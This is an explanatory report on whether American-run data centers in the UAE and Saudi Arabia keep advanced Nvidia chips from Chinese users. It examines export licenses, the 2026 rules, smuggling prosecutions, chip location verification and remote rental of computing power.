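# Do American-Run Data Centers Keep AI Chips in the Gulf Out of Chinese Hands?

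## The Gulf chip deals and the rules that govern them

Since May 2025 the United States has agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy very large numbers of advanced AI chips, the processors that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of these chips come from the American company Nvidia. The two Gulf states are installing them in new data centers, including an Abu Dhabi campus that its backers describe as the largest outside the United States. Washington restricts sales of these chips to China. Officials and companies defend the Gulf sales mainly by arguing that American firms will run much of the computing capacity. Critics in both parties doubt that this is enough to keep Chinese users from gaining access to it.

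The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022, reasoning that China would use them to build AI for weapons, surveillance and military planning. In October 2023 it extended the controls to more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly because China can still benefit from chips sold to a third country. This can happen through physical diversion, in which someone moves a chip to a place or owner that may not have it, or through remote access, in which a user rents the chip's computing power over a network. Suppliers therefore needed a license to send such chips to the Gulf. A license permits a particular export, and BIS can attach conditions to it.

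The Gulf governments want the chips to build their own AI industries. Abu Dhabi also hopes to sell computing power abroad, because nearly half the world's people live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, called the region's plans a huge bet on Nvidia. That dependence gives Washington leverage. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Biden administration's approach as offering access to American computing power subject to license conditions. It is harder to tell whether those conditions still apply in late 2026 than most coverage of the deals suggests.

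### Who owns the site and who runs it

"American-run" data centers in the Gulf operate under at least three different arrangements, though people on both sides of the argument speak of them as if they were all alike.

In the simplest arrangement, the site is owned and run by a hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle that operates very large cloud data centers worldwide. One American company buys the chips, controls the building and chooses the customers. Microsoft has its own data centers in the UAE, and *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that an Amazon cloud project in Saudi Arabia was ready to launch this year.

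At a Gulf-owned site, a local company runs the data center and controls access to it, though American firms may supply the hardware and rent some of the capacity. In Abu Dhabi that company is G42, the emirate's leading AI firm, whose infrastructure arm is Core42. In Saudi Arabia it is Humain, a state-backed AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

In the remaining, mixed arrangement, a Gulf company builds the site and an American company operates or rents it. The Abu Dhabi campus follows this pattern, and OpenAI's project there, Stargate UAE, is a tenancy. Humain has similar business. In October 2026 it added 84 megawatts of planned Nvidia capacity, including 50 megawatts for a US customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Much of the confusion in the debate starts with such sites,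 because defenders can accurately describe them as American-operated and critics as Emirati or Saudi property.

### From vetted sites to individual licenses

BIS wrote its first general rule for foreign data centers in October 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Under the rule, an operator could apply to become a data center validated end user. BIS would vet the site in advance, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without a license for each shipment. *New Data Center Validated End User Program*, by the law firm King & Spalding, includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar among the eligible locations.

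In its application, the operator must list its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it. It must also disclose dealings with anyone on the main US blacklists and describe each site's physical security and the rules for which employees may enter or log in. BIS also asks for the operator's cybersecurity and monitoring plans, its network design, its suppliers, how it manages tenants' identities if it sells cloud services, and how much computing each intended use requires. The host government must also give Washington assurances about safe and secure use.

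If the application succeeds, BIS can attach conditions case by case, depending on the risk. These may include barring people who work for entities or countries of concern, admitting US inspectors, and refusing to sell such customers computing power above a set threshold. Every authorized operator must also report twice a year on its chip inventory, its customers and how they use the computing power, and must open its records to on-site review. It may move chips elsewhere in the country only to another of its own authorized sites. Approval requires a unanimous vote of a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. On paper, these rules address both the diversion of chips and the rental of their computing power.

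Three months later, in January 2025, the Biden administration made the idea part of a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license for the most capable chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions. A company from any country not "of concern" could seek national validated status if it met the security requirements, and could then buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Buyers without that status, other than those in close allies, shared a limit of about 50,000 chips per country.

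Companies were to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told his enforcement staff to ignore it. The administration never formally rescinded it, and Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that it was still in the regulations in July 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) records that Kessler told Congress that same month that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule. In practice BIS went back to the older requirement, under which the most capable chips needed a license for the Gulf but not for most of the world.

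On May 15, 2025, two days after the announcement, President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a campus with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build it and several American companies would help operate it. The Commerce Department reported a UAE commitment to "stringent measures to prevent diversion" and a joint promise to improve know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the service. The computing power was to go to US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports* cites a Bloomberg figure of up to 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and much of the rest for American operations. The administration also struck a partnership with Saudi Arabia, and *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from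 the Georgetown University research center CSET, treats the two deals as possible prototypes for later ones. The governments published their aims but not the working terms, such as what a customer check must include or what happens if one fails.

An agreement between governments does not itself permit exports, so the chips still needed licenses. Microsoft obtained one in September 2025 for its UAE operations. The first Nvidia license under the May agreement also left out G42 and covered chips for sites that American companies operate, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. At that stage, operation by an American company was nearly a condition of getting the chips. G42 objected, and in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), a spokesperson insisted that the company could safely house the most advanced chips and own them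 too.

The US government changed its position within weeks. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain themselves, allowing each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, then among Nvidia's most advanced. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements when the department announced the approvals, which suggests some details were not yet settled.

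Most public information about the safeguards at G42 comes from the company itself. Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" with access controls, staff screening and continuous logging, which G42 developed with guidance from both governments to meet its license obligations. G42 also announced further measures that it had not yet put in place. The controls may well be good, but outsiders cannot check them against the license because its conditions are secret.

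### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licenses for the UAE's most important buyers. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* in the Federal Register, creates a list of approved entities as Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations.

| Recipient in the UAE | License for AI chips? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces | No | None |
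| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | None stated |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors not on the list | Yes | None stated |

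The exemption applies only if the ultimate consignee (the party that finally takes delivery) and all end users are on the list, so G42 can't use its own approval to pass chips to an unlisted Emirati firm.

In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027 or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS never defined the phrase. The list itself doesn't include that requirement, only a note that both approvals expire on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they expire, G42 would again need a license to buy chips, even for a data hall that an American company rents.

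The list names companies but sets no security requirements for them. BIS set no standard for guarding a site, no cap on the number of chips and no duty to report customers. It also did not require location verification, meaning technical means of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. The addresses for G42 and Core42 are marked "reserved". To explain its trust in the UAE, BIS praised the country's export controls and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) also cites the military partnership and the UAE's commitment to prevent diversion. These reasons concern the country and put no obligation on the operator of a data center in Abu Dhabi.

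The procedure is also lighter. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days whether to add a company, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, either of which can block a validated end user, have no stated role. BIS expects the rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year across all kinds of goods. That is a small reduction in paperwork, and the government could have attached conditions in each of those cases.

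Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, takes the opposite view. He argued that the upgrade will strengthen AI security and disputed "inaccurate" commentary about it, according to Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*. A short list has some merit, because BIS can watch ten companies more easily than a hundred, and the eight American ones have a great deal to lose from an export violation. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, nevertheless described the change as a loosening of controls, which it plainly is for the listed companies.

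BIS stated that a place on the list does not override Part 744, the portion of the regulations that restricts particular users and uses. As Covington explains, a supplier still needs a license to send the chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if that company takes delivery in the UAE. The supplier also needs a license if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chips will train AI models for such a company for military-intelligence purposes or weapons of mass destruction. No one may deal in a chip while aware of a high probability that a violation has occurred or will occur. These prohibitions carry penalties, but they depend heavily on what the supplier or operator knows, and they don't specify how an operator should find out.

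The July rule removed the UAE from the group of countries for which BIS had been enforcing the chip controls. To keep requiring licenses for unlisted Emirati buyers of the most capable chips, BIS relied on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had told its own staff not to enforce. If BIS formally rescinds that rule, it will lose the UAE requirement unless it adds it to another rule.

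### Which conditions still bind

Microsoft and G42 received chips under licenses with conditions. Do those conditions survive now that neither company needs a license?

On a plain reading of the regulations, the license conditions probably no longer apply. Under section 750.7(i), exporters and foreign buyers "are no longer bound" by license conditions once the same items can be shipped without a license. Past violations remain punishable, and the chips remain subject to the regulations, so G42 still could not ship them to China. But a promise to file reports or admit inspectors, if it existed only as a license condition, would have lapsed on July 10, 2026. BIS takes the same position on validated end users in its *SNAP-R FAQs*, which say that the conditions end when a rule change removes the license requirement.

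This is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. BIS does not mention earlier conditions in the July rule, and it does not appear to have publicly applied section 750.7(i) to the UAE. A lawyer could also argue that the most capable chips still formally need a license, since BIS left the worldwide requirement in place and made the exception through the new list. It is also unclear whether G42's old conditions would apply again if its approval expired in April 2027. BIS could settle these questions with a clear statement. Without one, the safeguards are weaker, because an operator has less reason to perform a duty if it doubts that the duty applies.

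Section 750.7(i) has no effect on promises made outside the licenses, whether between the two governments or in a private contract, so the May 2025 terms may still oblige the UAE to supervise these sites. Nobody without access to the terms can judge how strict any such obligation is. Morgan Lewis predicts that the security measures Emirati companies built for their earlier licenses will shape what Washington expects of others, but BIS can't fine a company for falling short of an expectation.

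The July rule covers only the UAE, so Humain, a Saudi state company, still needs licenses, and whatever conditions BIS attached to its chips still apply. On paper, an American hyperscaler in Abu Dhabi now operates under fewer export conditions than Humain does in Riyadh.

The validated end-user program, with its customer lists and inspections, does not appear to govern the Gulf campuses, though people commonly assume it does. The program still exists, and its security guidelines were in the regulations as of August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. Approved national operators would appear in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748, according to *New BIS License Types*. When BIS reissued that list in October 2024, its entries for companies such as AMD and Applied Materials were ordinary authorizations for facilities in China, unrelated to AI data centers. No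 Gulf data center is publicly known to have joined since. An unannounced listing is possible, but every known approval for these campuses rests on an individual license or on the 2026 list. On the public record, the Abu Dhabi campus's operators never had to meet the 2024 safeguards, so those safeguards can't be counted as protection for it.

### The claim and what would make it true

The case that the administration and the companies make for the deals rests on three premises:

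1. The chips stay in place. Nobody diverts them from the data centers to which the exporter sent them.
2. Chinese users are kept out. Companies that may not buy the chips cannot rent them either, directly or through someone else.
3. Those in charge keep their commitments. This includes the American operators, their Gulf partners and the officials who are supposed to check on both.

Physical security and customer screening can fail separately. Guarding a data center, however well, does not stop a customer in Shenzhen from signing up through a subsidiary. Both protections also depend on how well people apply them.

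Whether the safeguards are "adequate" also depends on which of two meanings people in this debate give the word. It can mean that China gains too little hardware or computing power to matter to its military or its leading AI developers, or that the arrangement carries less risk than the realistic alternatives. The second meaning requires a view about what those alternatives are. CSET warns that China is improving its own chips and expanding its cloud business abroad, so time may be running short for American partnerships in the Gulf. Someone who expects the Gulf to turn to Chinese suppliers will accept much more risk at an American-operated campus than someone who thinks the same chips would otherwise go into data centers in Texas.

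## Whether chips can be moved out of Gulf data centers

The best-known argument that the chips will stay put comes from David Sacks, who was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency when Washington struck the Gulf deals. He complained in July 2025 that stories about smuggling make people imagine "diamonds in a briefcase". Combs reports in *Do we have to alienate everybody?* that Sacks sees the machines as closer to mainframe computers and thinks inspectors can easily keep track of them in a data center. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also quotes his assurance that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute".

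People could count the racks in a Gulf data center by hand. Nvidia sells its GB300 processors in racks of 72, and each rack weighs more than a ton. The 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November 2025 would fill around 500 racks, which one person could count in an afternoon. CEPA estimates that the full 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus could power 2.5 million such chips, which would fill about 35,000 racks. A team with a list of serial numbers could check those in a few days.

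### Who counts the racks

At a site that Microsoft or Amazon owns, the operator does most of the counting, and it has a good commercial reason to count carefully because each rack costs millions of dollars. BIS has far fewer people to send. Its export control officer in the UAE has to cover every kind of controlled goods, and the July 2026 rule sets no timetable for visits to data centers. CEPA calls the agency understaffed, underfunded and poorly equipped. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says BIS's "extremely constrained resources" make a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible. Nvidia also inspects some customers' sites after shipment, but it gave no figure for these visits when it described them in November 2026.

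A count is also valid only for the day it is taken, and no published rule sets how often Gulf operators must repeat it.

Spare and replaced parts are harder to track than racks. Large data centers routinely replace failed components, and a rack looks the same from the aisle after a technician has swapped a board. An auditor would have to match the serial numbers of installed, spare and returned parts against the manufacturer's records to catch a working chip that someone has written off as broken. But stealing chips this way would be slow. If a site with 35,000 chips replaced 2 percent of them in a year, only 700 would pass through repair, and most of those really would be broken.

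Chips can also disappear before they reach the data center, while server makers, freight companies and warehouses are handling them. Nearly all the court evidence concerns this stage or buyers who never meant to keep the chips.

### How smugglers have obtained chips

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) put the value at $2.5 billion or more.

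The case bears on Sacks's argument because people did count these machines. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were dummy units and that the real servers had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. If each missing server held eight chips, a common configuration, they held nearly 17,000 in total, about half of G42's 2025 allowance. The indictment also describes a December 2025 recording in which a broker, Willy Sun, and others changed serial-number labels the night before a Commerce Department inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

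Taiwanese prosecutors brought a similar case in August 2026 against nine people, including Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the "central figure". It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The scheme involved 130 Nvidia B300 servers, and EconoTimes reported that 74 of them allegedly entered China. Those 74 would hold about 600 chips.

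Other American cases follow the same pattern on different scales. In Tampa, prosecutors allege that the buyer of record was a real-estate company that had never completed a property deal. A Los Angeles case concerns shipments with valid-looking paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore. A Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company's owner over more than $300 million worth of servers.

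None of these cases involves chips taken out of a hyperscaler's data center. The smugglers got them through resellers, brokers and shell companies, usually with a buyer who was part of the scheme. The buyer's complicity matters more than the size of the machines, because a complicit buyer can pay to ship heavy servers and has a reason to mislead inspectors. Diverting chips from Microsoft's own site in the UAE would require stealing them from Microsoft, which would notice they were missing.

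The record favors American ownership and, somewhat less clearly, American operation. At a Gulf-owned site, keeping chips from being moved depends on whether the owner wants to keep them. G42 has strong reasons to, since it could lose all future supplies if a diversion were proven. But the track record is short. Only a "first batch" of chips had reached G42 before July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

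An anonymous source told Reuters in February 2025 that organized smuggling to China had been traced to countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The article gives no quantity and names no data center, so this is evidence of a smuggling route through the UAE, but not of chips leaving a data center there. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Unlisted buyers in the UAE already needed licenses. The US government evidently trusts American buyers more than others in all these countries, which fits the pattern of the court cases.

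Insiders are probably better placed than inspectors to notice chips being diverted. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers for credible tips (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The House had not yet acted on it.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Location verification would let BIS check on chips between visits. In the version most advocates favor, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip replies using a secret cryptographic key so that another machine can't answer for it.

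Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the server receives the chip's reply within 5 milliseconds of sending its message, the two signals have traveled at most 1,000 kilometers in total, so the chip is within 500 kilometers of the server. A reply from 6,000 kilometers away, roughly the distance from Abu Dhabi to Beijing, would take at least 60 milliseconds. Even from the far west of China, about 2,600 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, it would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals are faster than signals in fiber, but even at the speed of light, a reply within 5 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 750 kilometers.

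A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply may just reflect a busy network or a roundabout cable route.

The method gives only a coarse location. A 500-kilometer circle around Abu Dhabi includes Qatar, Bahrain and part of southern Iran. Additional servers can narrow the area, and the former engineer Tim Fist told Reuters that the method works at the country level, according to TechSpot. It would not reveal that someone had moved a chip across the city to a different owner. A chip that is switched off does not respond, so an inspector has to check in person.

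The method also does not identify the user. If a developer in Shenzhen rents a chip in Abu Dhabi, the chip stays in Abu Dhabi and will pass every location test.

Technology for tracking chips exists at least as a prototype. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, points out that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use, and quotes Nvidia's statement that tracking software is "technically feasible to develop".

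In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, then an optional tool for monitoring chips across data centers. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, a small program on the customer's servers collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, and the system combines this with signal delay to estimate where the chips are. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, while the UAE agreement reportedly allowed for up to 500,000 a year.

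Nvidia's requirement to use its tracker exempts American hyperscalers, so it does not cover the operators of the "American-run" sites. It appears to be meant for companies like Core42 and Humain, though Nvidia did not name any. If G42 and Core42 "become U.S. companies" by April 2027, as BIS wants, they might be exempt too. Nvidia has declined to say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

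### The Chip Security Act and the chipmakers

Congress may require location verification. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led a House companion bill. Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed.

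An August draft filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require that advanced chips have a location-verification mechanism before they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chipmakers would have to report possible diversion, and the Commerce Department would study further measures, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

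Foster originally also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper license. The draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyzes has no such mandatory kill switch and excludes consumer hardware. It defers more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a study.

The protection the law would add in the Gulf depends on which mechanism the Commerce Department chose. The bill would allow facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). With an attestation, an operator would only be vouching for its own chips. On the draft's timetable, a law passed this month might not bind any exporter until late 2027, and it would not require Gulf owners to add tracking to chips already installed.

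The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and its rival AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. Still, the association's doubts are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's decision eight months later to impose a tracking tool on its customers.

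The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law raises a different objection, that the law might make American chips less secure because attackers could exploit the new tracking features. This is a reason for careful design, and the draft tells the Commerce Secretary to ensure the mechanisms introduce no exploitable weaknesses. The risk is also smaller for a program that only reports a chip's location than for one that can disable the chip.

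Nvidia criticized the Biden-era controls on chip sales and welcomed the decision to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2026 it wrote that it trusted Congress and the administration to limit which chips go to "countries of concern", while it would compete to build "in every approved region". The Gulf is now an approved region. AMD also has a commercial interest there, since Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund agreed in 2025 to acquire several hundred thousand Nvidia and AMD chips. A tracking law would apply to both suppliers, whereas Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's own product.

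The bill was not law at the start of December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July its backers expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an item from Senator Banks's office. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

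Congress was still considering the tracking requirement on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated an up to 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

### What G42 runs and what it has promised

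G42 has proposed its own tracking system. In its 2026 announcement of an "assurance framework", G42 mixed controls that it says already exist with others that it only intends to build.

| Described as existing | Announced as an intention |
|---|---|
| Physical and digital access controls | Verification of each regulated chip's location and physical control |
| Staff screening and authorization | A continuous view of where the chips are and who is authorized to use them |
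| Continuous monitoring and logging | Cryptographic tracking of how customers use the computing power |
| Separation of regulated systems from others | Formal channels for sharing information with regulators |

The controls on the left make up G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which the company says follows principles from NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. They are ordinary good practice for a secure data center and would make theft by an outsider or a junior employee difficult. But because G42 runs them, they don't let Washington check the inventory independently.

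The planned measures would be more valuable, especially tracking how the chips are used, which signal delay can't show. G42 gave no date for any of them. They don't count as safeguards until G42 puts them into operation and lets someone else check the results.

### Damage from the war with Iran

Iran has so far harmed American-run data centers in the Gulf far more than any smuggler is known to have. On March 7, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles again hit Amazon sites in Bahrain, Just Security reported. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have struck Amazon's central data infrastructure there, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data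 hub in Bahrain* (2026).

Amazon has confirmed serious losses, though not every detail of the Iranian account. According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026), the company announced in September that it could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its UAE data zones, and customers had to move their work to other regions. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers in both countries lost data permanently. The Revolutionary Guards have also threatened Stargate UAE in a video, but satellite images show that construction there is continuing.

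None of this gives China any chips, and there are no reports of looting at the damaged sites. But the damage makes the chips harder to count, because someone has to account for destroyed and salvaged servers while inspectors may be unable to visit. The war could also change who runs the region's data centers. Just Security estimates that even moderate wartime delays and insurance costs would push returns on a UAE data center below those on an American one, and suggests that hyperscalers may hesitate to build more there. If they hold back, a larger share of the Gulf's chips will be in data centers that G42 and Humain own and run.

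## Whether Chinese companies can rent the chips remotely

Counting the racks or testing the chips' location does not show who is using them. US law let Chinese companies rent the chips for most of the time since the Gulf deals began. In November 2026, BIS restricted such rentals for large customers, and protection at the Gulf campuses now depends heavily on how that rule works in practice.

### Why renting was not an export

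Export controls apply when someone sends a chip, a program or technical data abroad, or hands it to someone else within a foreign country. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not such a transfer, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The customer receives the results of a calculation but not the chip. A data center could therefore rent chips to a company that could not lawfully buy them.

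The location of a data center and the nationality of its operator made little difference to whether Chinese companies could legally rent its chips remotely. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described operators in Southeast Asia and the Middle East as generally free to offer Chinese customers such rentals. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, noted that they were legal even inside the United States. Officials' promise that American companies would run the Gulf sites therefore did not, on its own, rule out Chinese customers. Microsoft or Oracle could turn them away under company policy or because a license required it, but the general law required them to do so only for certain military and weapons uses.

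BIS's one direct tool is its power to forbid a buyer, as a condition of an export license, to rent the chips to particular customers. Tan wrote in May 2026 that BIS had not historically used this power over foreign data centers. But in January 2026, BIS set a similar condition on chip sales to China itself. That rule, in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep prohibited parties from gaining remote access.

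The unpublished conditions on Microsoft's, G42's and Humain's licenses may be comparable. But the listed companies in the UAE no longer need licenses for new chips, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to.

### Whether a cloud customer is an "end user"

The July rule's exemption applies only if "all end users" are on the approved-entity list. If a cloud customer counts as an end user, Microsoft can't use the exemption for chips it rents to an unlisted company, and the rule closes the rental gap by itself.

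A cloud customer probably doesn't count as an end user. Section 748.5(f) of the regulations describes an end user as the person abroad who both receives the item and ultimately uses it, and a cloud customer uses a chip without receiving it. BIS reasoned the same way in 2009. If cloud customers did count, Microsoft would need a license before renting an hour of computing to a hospital in Dubai, which would be odd because selling cloud services is the main reason hyperscalers build there. BIS could still adopt that reading, but until it does, the end-user wording is not a reliable safeguard against remote rental.

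BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026 leaves the same gap. In its Federal Register summary, BIS said it would enforce the license requirement for the most capable chips against any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, "wherever located". A Chinese cloud company that opened a data hall in Dubai through an Emirati subsidiary would need a license to equip it with those chips. If the company rented G42's chips instead, the guidance would not apply, because no chips would be delivered to it.

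### The November 2026 rule

BIS changed its approach with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule controls the supply of chips to data centers that rent to Chinese companies, but it does not redefine renting as an export. BIS (2026) said the rule should prevent companies from avoiding the chip controls through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

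Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived.

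"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 and its newer B200 about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Those 330 B200s would fill fewer than five of the 72-chip racks described earlier. BIS adds up the computing power across linked data centers, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's computing among them.

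The rule should apply in full to the UAE because BIS put it in Part 744 of the regulations, which still binds the companies on the approved-entity list. Microsoft, OpenAI and G42 can still receive chips without a license, but not for a data center they know will exceed the limit. This protection is much stronger than anything in the July rule.

The license requirement has several weak points. It does not ban these rentals, since BIS can grant a license. It also depends on what the supplier or operator knows about the customer. Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company like G42, which wants more chips every year, but less so for an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

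The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. Applying the exception requires knowing what the customer is doing with the chips. The rule is interim and open for comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change the limit or the exception.

In the same rule, BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, its basis for requiring licenses when unlisted Emirati companies buy the most capable chips. The UAE is not in Morrison Foerster's list of the country groups and five additional countries for which BIS restored or added license requirements. BIS may have preserved the Emirati requirement elsewhere. If it did not, the requirement has lapsed, and an unlisted cloud company in Dubai could buy these chips without a license, provided it kept its Chinese business below the limit.

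### The known rentals and their size

The best-documented rentals are in Asia. Tan cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

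Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating for possibly diverting chips to China, also sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in the region, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

None of these rentals was in the Gulf, but that is only mildly reassuring. The deals were generally lawful and the companies had no duty to publish them, so similar deals in the Gulf could have gone unreported. The Gulf's largest sites are also new, so Chinese customers have had little time to rent chips there.

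A comparison with G42's 2025 allowance of 35,000 GB300s gives a sense of scale.

| Rental | Chips | Share of a 35,000-chip license | Multiple of the November 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | Under 7% | About 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | About 43% | About 45 |

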